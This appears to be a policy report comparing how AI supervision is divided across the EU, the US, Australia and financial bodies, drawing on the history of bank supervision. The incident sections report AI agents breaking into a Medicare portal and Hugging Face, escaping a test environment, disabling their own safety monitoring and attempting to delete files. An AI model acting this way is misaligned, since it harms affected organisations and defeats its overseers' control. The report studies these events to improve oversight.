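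### The one-stop shop for privacy

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to companies that handle the personal data of people in the EU. Each member country has its own data protection authority, so a company with users across the EU could face 27 investigations into the same conduct. To prevent this, the GDPR's "one-stop shop" gives the lead to the authority in the country where the company has its main EU office. That authority acts much like a home regulator in banking.

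A company cannot choose its lead authority just by renting an office. In February 2024 the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, advised that a company's EU headquarters determines its lead authority only if managers there decide how the company uses data and can put those decisions into effect. If managers make those decisions outside the EU, the company has no lead authority and every national authority can act against it. Under a similar test, Luxembourg would not have qualified as BCCI's home, because the bank's managers worked in London.

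A cross-border case has four steps.

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to object, with reasons. If the lead authority accepts an objection, it revises the draft and gives them two more weeks.
3. If it rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months in a complex case. If it fails, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority.
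4. The lead authority has one month to issue a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

A supervisory college of bank regulators has no equivalent of the third step, because it cannot overrule the home regulator. In WhatsApp's case, that step led to a much larger fine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead authority, proposed a fine of 30 to 50 million euros for failing to tell users properly how it used their data. Eight other authorities objected to parts of the draft decision. After the Board ruled on the dispute, the Irish regulator imposed a fine of 225 million euros in 2021.

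The time limits add up to about four and a half months if the lead authority refers the dispute at once. But the GDPR set no deadline for the investigation that comes first. In the WhatsApp case, the Irish regulator took two years to produce a draft decision.

An urgency procedure lets other authorities act in the meantime. In exceptional circumstances, an authority can take measures in its own country for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent ruling, which the Board must give within two weeks. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used the procedure against Meta's targeted advertising in July 2023. That October, the Board told the Irish regulator to extend Norway's ban to every country that applies the GDPR.

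### ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the Irish regulator

Italy's data protection authority could act against ChatGPT without the urgency procedure because OpenAI, the chatbot's American developer, had no office in the EU, so the one-stop shop did not apply. On 30 March 2023 the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it on 28 April with a fuller privacy notice, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of data in training.

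The other authorities had no lead regulator to follow, and any of them could act against OpenAI, so in April 2023 the Board set up a task force to exchange information about ChatGPT. OpenAI then opened an Irish office, which became its main European establishment in February 2024. This made the Irish regulator the main authority overseeing the company, responsible for anything that continued after the move. Italy sent its file to the Irish regulator but kept its case about earlier conduct, and fined OpenAI 15 million euros in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the decision in court.

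When the Italian authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, what data its chatbot collected, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation. The authority acted quickly against both companies, but OpenAI changed its service because it wanted Italian customers. An order has much less effect on a company that has no staff or assets in Europe and is willing to lose the market.

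Ireland's regulator is the lead authority for many of the largest technology firms, including Google, Meta and X. It has mostly influenced their AI plans before reaching any formal decision. Google delayed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in June 2023 after the regulator said it had received too little information. In June 2024 Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts at the regulator's request. That August the regulator took X to Ireland's High Court over the use of posts to train Grok. X agreed within days to suspend the practice, and the case ended in September when X made that commitment permanent.

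These results came much faster than the decision on WhatsApp, but the other authorities had no draft decision to object to. They had more influence over the general rules. The Irish regulator asked the Board how privacy law applies to training AI models, and the Board replied in December 2024 that a developer may sometimes rely on its own "legitimate interest" if people's rights do not outweigh it. Meta resumed training in May 2025. Hamburg's authority considered an urgency order to stop the training in Germany, but decided against it after a Cologne court refused to block the training.

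In November 2025 EU legislators adopted a reform to speed up cross-border cases, but it applies only from April 2027. Authorities will normally have 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. The lead authority must also send the others an early summary of the main issues, so that they can disagree before it has spent years investigating. The reform would have saved months in the WhatsApp case, but in an AI case the developer may still have replaced the model before the 15 months are over.

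### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU AI Act divides supervision mainly by type of product, not by where a company is based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. According to the Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities, which check product safety, supervise the systems that companies build and use.

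The AI Board, which has a representative from each member country, advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently. Unlike the privacy board, it cannot decide cases. At its tenth meeting, on 18 November 2026, members compared their experience of enforcement and agreed that the Board would elect its chair for two-year terms, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

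The Commission settles disputes between countries. A national authority that restricts a dangerous system must tell the Commission and the other countries, which normally have three months to object. If any country objects, the Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. If it was, every country must act against the system. Otherwise, the first country must withdraw its restriction. This process should prevent a long stalemate, but it means the Commission rules on other supervisors' decisions while being a supervisor itself.

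Only some of the law applied by December 2026. The AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and authorities could enforce the bans on certain practices and the new transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December, as Help Net Security notes. The detailed duties for high-risk systems would not apply for another year, or longer for systems built into regulated products.

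EU countries had to name their authorities by August 2025, but many were not ready. By March 2026 the Commission's list showed national contact points for only eight of the 27, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Danes still had no national supervisor to complain to in August 2026.

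Ireland acted early but divided the work among some 15 authorities, Euronews (2025) reported. *Ready, Set, Regulate* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that they sit on a joint committee, which first met in September 2025, and that Ireland planned to have a national AI office coordinating them by August 2026. Dividing the work this way makes sense because a transport regulator knows more about trains than a new AI agency would. But the Irish office will have to coordinate agencies in one small country that number about half as many as the countries on the AI Board.

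### The amendments of July 2026

The EU changed this division in an amending package, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), before most of the division had come into use. The European Parliament had approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Since 2 August, the AI Office alone has supervised AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. It also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

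| AI system | Supervisor under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that built its model | AI Office |
| A chatbot built into a very large social network | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a German start-up builds on another company's model | German authority for the tool; AI Office for the model |
| A model developer's own system inside a medical device | National authority |
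| A model developer's own system for the safe running of an electricity grid | National authority |

A single product can still have two supervisors. If a Californian developer sold its own tool for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise the developer. A German authority would supervise the recruitment agency that used the tool, because the agency belongs to a different company.

The package gives the AI Office wide powers over the systems in its remit. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. A national judge may have to authorise a visit, but can check only whether it is arbitrary or excessive, not whether it is necessary. The AI Office can also make a company's promises binding and charge the company for investigating violations. But its officials can enter only premises in the EU, and most frontier developers keep their engineers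 and records elsewhere. The Bank of England faced the same difficulty when BCCI's records were moved to Abu Dhabi.

National authorities gave up the power to act first in these cases. Under the GDPR, Italy could stop ChatGPT within its borders on its own. An Italian official who suspects that ChatGPT violates the AI Act must instead send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will investigate. The package has no equivalent of the three-month emergency order in privacy law. Italy's data protection authority can still use the GDPR if the problem involves personal data, but not if a chatbot gives dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data.

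In return, the AI Office must warn a country's authority before restricting a system there, and must notify the authority in a company's home country before inspecting the company. Developers of high-risk systems in its remit will report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the country where the developer or its legal representative is located. The rule does not mention the country where the harm happened. If a fault in an Irish company's system injured people in Poland, the report would therefore go to the AI Office and the Irish authorities, and the Polish authorities would have to rely on one of them to share it voluntarily.

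On balance, the change improves oversight of the largest developers. Twenty-seven national authorities would have struggled to hire enough people who could test a frontier model, and several would have repeated the same tests. The euro area made a similar choice for its largest banks in 2014. But if the AI Office neglects a problem, nobody else can take it up under the same law.

### Overlaps inside the Commission

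Some duplication remains within the Commission. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the risks their services create. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so OpenAI answers to one Commission team for the service and to the AI Office for the model. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the policy institute interface, thinks both the Digital Services Act and the AI Act are needed, because the former does not regulate how developers train models. She recommends that the two teams link their risk assessments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

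The amending package partly follows this approach. For AI systems in large platforms, officials start from the risk assessment and audit the company has already produced under the platform law. But the package's preamble states that officials may use information gathered under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This protects a company from having to incriminate itself in a second case. It also lets a company force two teams in the same institution to request the same documents separately, the kind of waste the package was meant to remove.

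### Staffing and pace

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Of these, 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. The amending package requires "adequate" resources without giving a number.

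Whether this is enough depends on how the AI Office uses its staff. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and use its new powers early, because the first three to six months would set the tone for years. A team of 38 could plausibly follow five or six developers closely, but not while also checking every chatbot in the office's remit.

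On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models. By November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

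Critics want regulators to do more than ask questions. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Three research and advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for officials who could check claims about computing power and test results. Bank regulators also relied on what Herstatt and BCCI reported about themselves.

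A larger staff would not fix two of the problems. The first is a gap in the law. Uuk's October newsletter summarises a New York Times investigation that found the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. It was therefore unclear whether the law applied when OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The second is political pressure. After the Commission announced a fine of 890 million euros for Google under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. No host regulator in the banking record had to consider a threat like that when deciding whether to impose an ordinary fine.

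### Who acts in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. State governments have passed the main laws on frontier developers, and federal agencies apply older laws to the parts of AI those laws cover.

California's law came first, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December 2025. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the successor to the banking department that kept BCCI out of New York in the 1970s. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing consensus on such published safety frameworks, so a developer can probably satisfy both states with much the same document.

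The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest of the federal agencies. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, such as breaking published safety promises. It cannot require testing before a model's release, and in most cases it cannot fine a company for a first violation.

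The FTC may be the most useful American counterpart for foreign regulators. A 2006 law lets it share confidential information with foreign agencies and act on conduct in the United States that harms people abroad. This could help the Brazilian engineer whose job application was wrongly marked down by a Californian model, if the developer had made false claims about the model. The law expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

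Other agencies supervise AI in the industries they regulate. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews it in medical devices, and the road safety regulator investigates crashes of automated cars. These agencies know their industries well, but each examines products, not the general-purpose model that a product may be built on. If one model failed in the same way in a hospital, a bank and a car, three agencies might each find only a third of the evidence.

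### The fight over state law

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Members of Congress then offered federal rules in exchange for limits on state laws. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July, a bill called the FRONTIER Act proposed uniform national standards to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

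There is a reasonable case for a single federal law, because developers release one model for the whole country and fifty separate state tests would duplicate work. But the drafts would have replaced state laws already in force with federal ones that might be weaker. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told ArcaMax that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

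BCCI's history supports the coalition, because state and local officials in New York acted against the bank before the Federal Reserve did. Duplicate supervisors are expensive, but a second supervisor sometimes finds problems that the first missed.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 the sponsors of the three main federal proposals no longer sought to override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but the proposals differ on who would test AI models.

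| Proposal | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Government safety standards, tested before a company uses a model even internally |

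The SAFE AI Act, the strictest proposal, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing centre for testing AI, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight. This could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

Supporters of private verifiers argue that government cannot keep up with the technology. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, favours a competitive market in which they are accountable for real outcomes. But a developer might choose the verifier most likely to approve its model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than private ones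 because there are only about five frontier labs. In a critique of a similar plan, it also warns that a requirement to test before release is only as strong as the testing agency's staff and tools.

Each proposal would add a federal supervisor without removing the existing ones. A developer in California would answer to both the Commerce Department and the state, and the FTC would keep its consumer cases unless Congress said otherwise. Some work would be duplicated, though less if the states accepted the federal test results. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after it passed, so the sponsors do not have to resolve the overlap soon.

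Passing any of these bills will be difficult. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven AI bills had left House committees by mid-September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. They may have a better chance in the next Congress because Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump could still veto any that pass.

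### An industry-funded regulator

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of supervisor, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for them, inspects them and can expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Under his plan, developers would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar idea, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

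The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published plans around the same time as Hassabis. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three leaders wanted independent testing and a single American-led body instead of separate state or national rules. Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further than Hassabis and asked for a federal agency that could block a release, as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

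Industry funding would let the body pay enough to hire people who now work for the developers. But FINRA is an imperfect comparison, because more than 3,000 brokerage firms fund it and it can offend any one of them without putting much of its budget at risk. If five AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It recommends that AI companies not fund the writing of safety standards, although they could pay for shared testing equipment.

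FINRA also depends on the SEC, which supervises it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body with the power to keep a model off the market would probably need a similar federal supervisor, and Congress has not created one. A FINRA-style body is therefore better seen as an addition to one of the three bills than as a substitute for them.

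According to the article, officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept standards from an American body that the industry funds. The body might also keep its findings secret, because a test showing that a model can help attack a power grid would be useful to an attacker. Foreign regulators would then have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence or having a say in who funded the work.

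### Three kinds of fault

Regulators are most likely to miss a dangerous fault in a model that its developer has not yet released. The EU's law generally does not cover the testing stage. California's partly does, because it requires large developers to give state officials summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. California's emergency office may therefore learn of such a fault before any regulator in Brussels or Washington that has the expertise to assess it.

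If a popular chatbot misleads its users, the more likely problem is duplication. The AI Office, the Commission's platform team and the Irish privacy regulator could all investigate in Europe, as could the FTC and any number of state attorneys general in the United States. This is wasteful but not very dangerous, since one competent investigation is enough to find the fault.

Deadlock matters most when regulators need to stop a released model quickly. The AI Office has the legal power to order a general-purpose model off the European market, and no national authority can veto it, so the main obstacles are its small staff and fear of American retaliation. US officials would have to persuade the developer or find an older law that a court would accept. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, therefore has weaker legal power to stop their models than the EU, a host regulator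 with far less access to the people who built them.

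## 2026: AI incidents across borders and who was told

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was running the agent internally, so no Australian had bought it as a product. The Australian government did not hear of the break-in until September.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

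Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released them to parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. OpenAI's agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it retrieved public and non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal. (Some accounts give 18 June, which was still the date in California.) OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

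| Date in Australia | Who learned of the breach | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team | 54 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | 92 |

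Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only because another of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which led the company to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs.

OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting and OpenAI's own account, the company wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed report. It now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A security researcher who finds a flaw in somebody else's website can reasonably take time to describe it well, but OpenAI had less excuse to wait because its own agent had already used the flaw.

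The company nevertheless reported the matter as a researcher would, emailing Services Australia's public address for security tips on 10 September and describing a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and began dealing with the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.

Australia was responsible for the remaining delay. Services Australia spent several days confirming the weakness. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

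Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI's disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The complaint is fair, although Australian agencies can be slower. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an official audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia had reported to the privacy regulator since 2018. In 117 cases, the agency had known about the breach for 50 days or more before reporting it. The two delays are not quite comparable, since Services Australia was telling a regulator about its own breaches and OpenAI was telling a victim. The audit suggests that late reporting would remain a general problem even if AI companies behaved perfectly.

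A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay, because such deadlines normally run from discovery. If OpenAI had been given fifteen days from 12 August to report, and Australian officials had still taken nine days to alert the prime minister's office, the office would have learned on day 78 instead of day 92. With a 72-hour limit, it would have learned on day 66. Developers can shorten the 54 days before discovery only by monitoring their agents more closely while they run.

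### Which laws required a warning

Probably none of the main laws on data breaches and AI incidents required OpenAI to warn Australia. Under Australia's privacy law, an organisation that holds personal information must tell the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, and the people affected, about a breach likely to cause serious harm. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which held the data, and not on OpenAI, whose agent broke in. It would not have applied if OpenAI was right that the agent saw no personal information.

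The American and European laws on frontier AI do put duties on developers, but they direct reports mainly to their own officials.

| Law | Who must receive a report | Why it did not help Australia |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | The state's Office of Emergency Services, and an authority with jurisdiction if danger is imminent | Covers catastrophes and loss of control that kills or injures someone |
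| New York's frontier AI law | A new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU | Sends nothing to governments outside the EU, and generally exempts testing before release |

A worse breach would not necessarily have produced a faster warning. If the agent had shut down hospital systems in Sydney and patients had died, California's law would probably have given OpenAI 15 days to report to the state's emergency office. If people were still in imminent danger, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The law lets the emergency office pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. In banking, there are at least guidelines under which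 the home regulator should warn the host regulator.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI told any American authority about the Medicare breach before it wrote to Services Australia. California exempts such reports from its public-records law, so Australian officials could not have looked up even a voluntary report made there.

Criminal law is another possibility. TechCrunch reported that Australia said it would investigate whether the break-in was illegal. But hacking laws generally depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody appears to have told this agent to break in. Prosecutors can also act only after they learn of an offence, so a criminal penalty would do little to ensure the victim was warned in time.

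### Australia's response

OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the company had named four affected agencies and set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk. OpenAI also offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose such incidents.

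In early October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary committee on AI. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Anthropic appeared at the same hearing. Australian members of parliament could question both companies within weeks of learning about the breach, without help from an American regulator. But they depended on the companies' willingness to attend, which was strong while the story was in the news and both wanted Australian customers.

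The government created its own taskforce and ordered its agencies to conduct a rapid review. It also plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027, and the breach has strengthened the case for it. Albanese had said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to an earlier Information Age article, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

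An Australian reporting law could work reasonably well against OpenAI, which sells its services in the country and would not want to lose that market. Italy had similar leverage in 2023, when its privacy authority got OpenAI to change ChatGPT. The law would be much weaker against a foreign developer with no Australian business, whose agents could reach Australian websites just as easily. It would also need to cover developers' internal agents, because the one that entered the Medicare portal was not on sale anywhere.

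Some improvements need no legislation or foreign cooperation. Services Australia already has a 24-hour cyber security centre. If a developer's urgent notices went there instead of to an inbox that staff read once a day, the agency could start work within minutes. It could also tell the national cyber coordinator before it had confirmed every detail.

### Other incidents in 2026

The Medicare breach is unusual because its timeline is public. For most of the year's other incidents, outsiders can learn roughly what an agent did, but not which authority was told or when.

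News reports on the Hugging Face break-in identified the victim company, but it is unclear which government OpenAI told first. By November, the EU's AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that any information it had already received was not enough. However, it is reasonable for a regulator to be asking follow-up questions after four months.

*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that tests at Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also led to models taking unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. The institute is part of the British government, so one government knew about its case as soon as the testers did. If the affected system was abroad, the institute could still have faced OpenAI's problem of finding the right foreign official to call. Whether any government heard promptly about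 the Anthropic and Meta cases depended on the companies.

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most dated from May or June, before the company began the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. Four days later it described two more recent cases in which agents had weakened its own safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both happened inside the company, so no foreign government had an obvious claim to be warned.

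Publishing an incident informs every country at once, but a developer cannot safely publish a weakness before the victim has fixed it. The victim needs private notice first, and its government may need it too if the same weakness exists elsewhere. Proposals for joint incident reporting are meant to meet this need, but in 2026 each developer still chose whom to tell.

### What the Financial Stability Board did

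Financial authorities already had an international body that could discuss these risks. In June, the FSB (2026) published a draft list of 12 "sound practices" for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. Four cover how the whole firm governs AI, six cover the development and use of particular systems, and the last two cover cyber security and reliance on outside suppliers.

The practices are weaker than the Basel capital rules, which were already soft law. The FSB said it did not intend to set an international standard and had not written the practices to address the latest risks from frontier models, although some of the practices would help. Firms had until 22 July to comment. Skadden still expected the practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026). This is plausible because an examiner with no rule on AI agents will look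 for an agreed description of good management.

The final version came out on 15 October and covers agents, documentation and outside suppliers in more detail, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One of its case studies resembles the Medicare breach on a small scale. A large life insurer found in its own tests that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete files. Under the FSB's practices, the insurer would also have a record of where it uses AI, an assessment of the risks and a person responsible for them.

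Frontier AI became a larger concern for the FSB over the summer. On 31 August its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB (2026) summarises the letter as a warning that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk and undermine confidence in markets. Bailey was particularly worried that many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so one attack could disrupt them all at once. He wrote that these risks "will not respect national borders", as quoted in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026).

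Australia belongs to the G20, so its government received this general warning, that frontier models could attack important systems, ten days before Services Australia received OpenAI's email. OpenAI had by then known about its model's Medicare breach for at least 19 days without telling the government.

Bailey also wrote that many jurisdictions lack procedures for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*. He asked governments to prioritize safe and responsible release "on a global basis". Seers reported that the United States had at one point limited Anthropic's Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, to American nationals. Such a limit may keep the model away from criminals, but it can also stop foreign banks from using it to find their own weaknesses. Bailey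 could ask the American government to consider those banks, but the FSB could not force it to.

The FSB's letter of 12 October (2026), published before a G20 meeting in Bangkok, presented the finished practices and again listed AI among the risks to the financial system. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reproduces the announcement that the safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of the FSB's work in 2027. Members confirmed AI as a priority in November. By then they were also worried about the debt companies were taking on to invest in AI, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026).

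### What the Board cannot do

The financial authorities in the FSB do not supervise AI developers as such, and the FSB cannot require OpenAI to test a model, delay a release or report a break-in. The FSB (2026) acknowledged these limits in August, when it said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise".

Its members have some indirect influence. A bank supervisor can require a bank to get promises from its AI supplier, such as prompt notice of security incidents. If enough large banks insisted on the same clause, a developer might find it easier to adopt the practice for all its customers. The European Union and Britain also have laws that let financial regulators oversee technology companies that many banks depend on. But these powers protect the financial system, which does not include a statistics website for public health insurance.

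The FSB's work on incident reports has the same limit. International Finance notes that the FSB has finalised a common format for financial firms to report operational failures. If attackers used one AI model to disrupt banks in London and Singapore on the same morning, and both banks reported in this format, their regulators could quickly compare the cases and see that the same model was involved. The format would not have helped Services Australia, because no bank was a victim and AI developers do not file such reports.

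In September Bailey called for an AI "kill switch" ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). A bank supervisor could reasonably require banks to be able to turn off the AI agents they use. But if a developer is running an agent inside its own company, turning it off would be up to the developer or a government with power over it.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

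OpenAI and Anthropic responded to demands for more outside scrutiny by letting independent evaluators work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic employees. It compared them to resident bank examiners, government officials who work full-time at the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

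OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners fits the access better than it fits the powers.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Resident examiner at a large American bank |
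|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company | Federal law |
| What the firm can keep back | Narrow redactions from reports | Confidential information in reports; it can also ask for delays | Very little; examiners can see all of the bank's affairs |
| Who gets the findings | The public, after redactions | The public, after redactions | The supervisory agency and the bank, in confidence |
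| What can follow a bad finding | Publicity | Publicity | Orders, fines and the removal of managers |

Bank examiners and AI assessors are also funded differently. National banks pay for their supervision through compulsory fees to the government, so they cannot punish a strict examiner by withholding money. METR protects its judgement by relying on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing power. The position of OpenAI's assessors is less clear. Goodfire, for instance, is a commercial company whose investors include Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Its findings may still be right, but a bank examiner could not have such a tie to a competitor of the bank.

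Neither company's terms appear to give any government a right to the unredacted findings, so American and Australian officials would both read the published version. The EU's AI Office is probably best placed to see more because, unlike any Australian regulator, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and could ask for the full report.

Published AI evaluations give host countries one advantage that they lack in banking supervision. A bank examiner's findings reach a foreign regulator only if the home regulator passes them on, and in 1990 the Bank of England did not volunteer to the Federal Reserve what it knew about BCCI. The Australian and US governments can read METR's published reports at the same time. The evaluators also have technical skills that many governments cannot easily hire.

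But an evaluator's report does not replace a warning. Suppose METR staff had been working at OpenAI in August 2026 and had read the security team's record of the Medicare breach. They could have urged the company to tell Services Australia, and might have mentioned the delay in a later report, but a duty of confidentiality might well have stopped them from calling Services Australia themselves. A bank examiner who found something similar would tell their own agency, whose officials could then call the foreign regulator under an information-sharing agreement.

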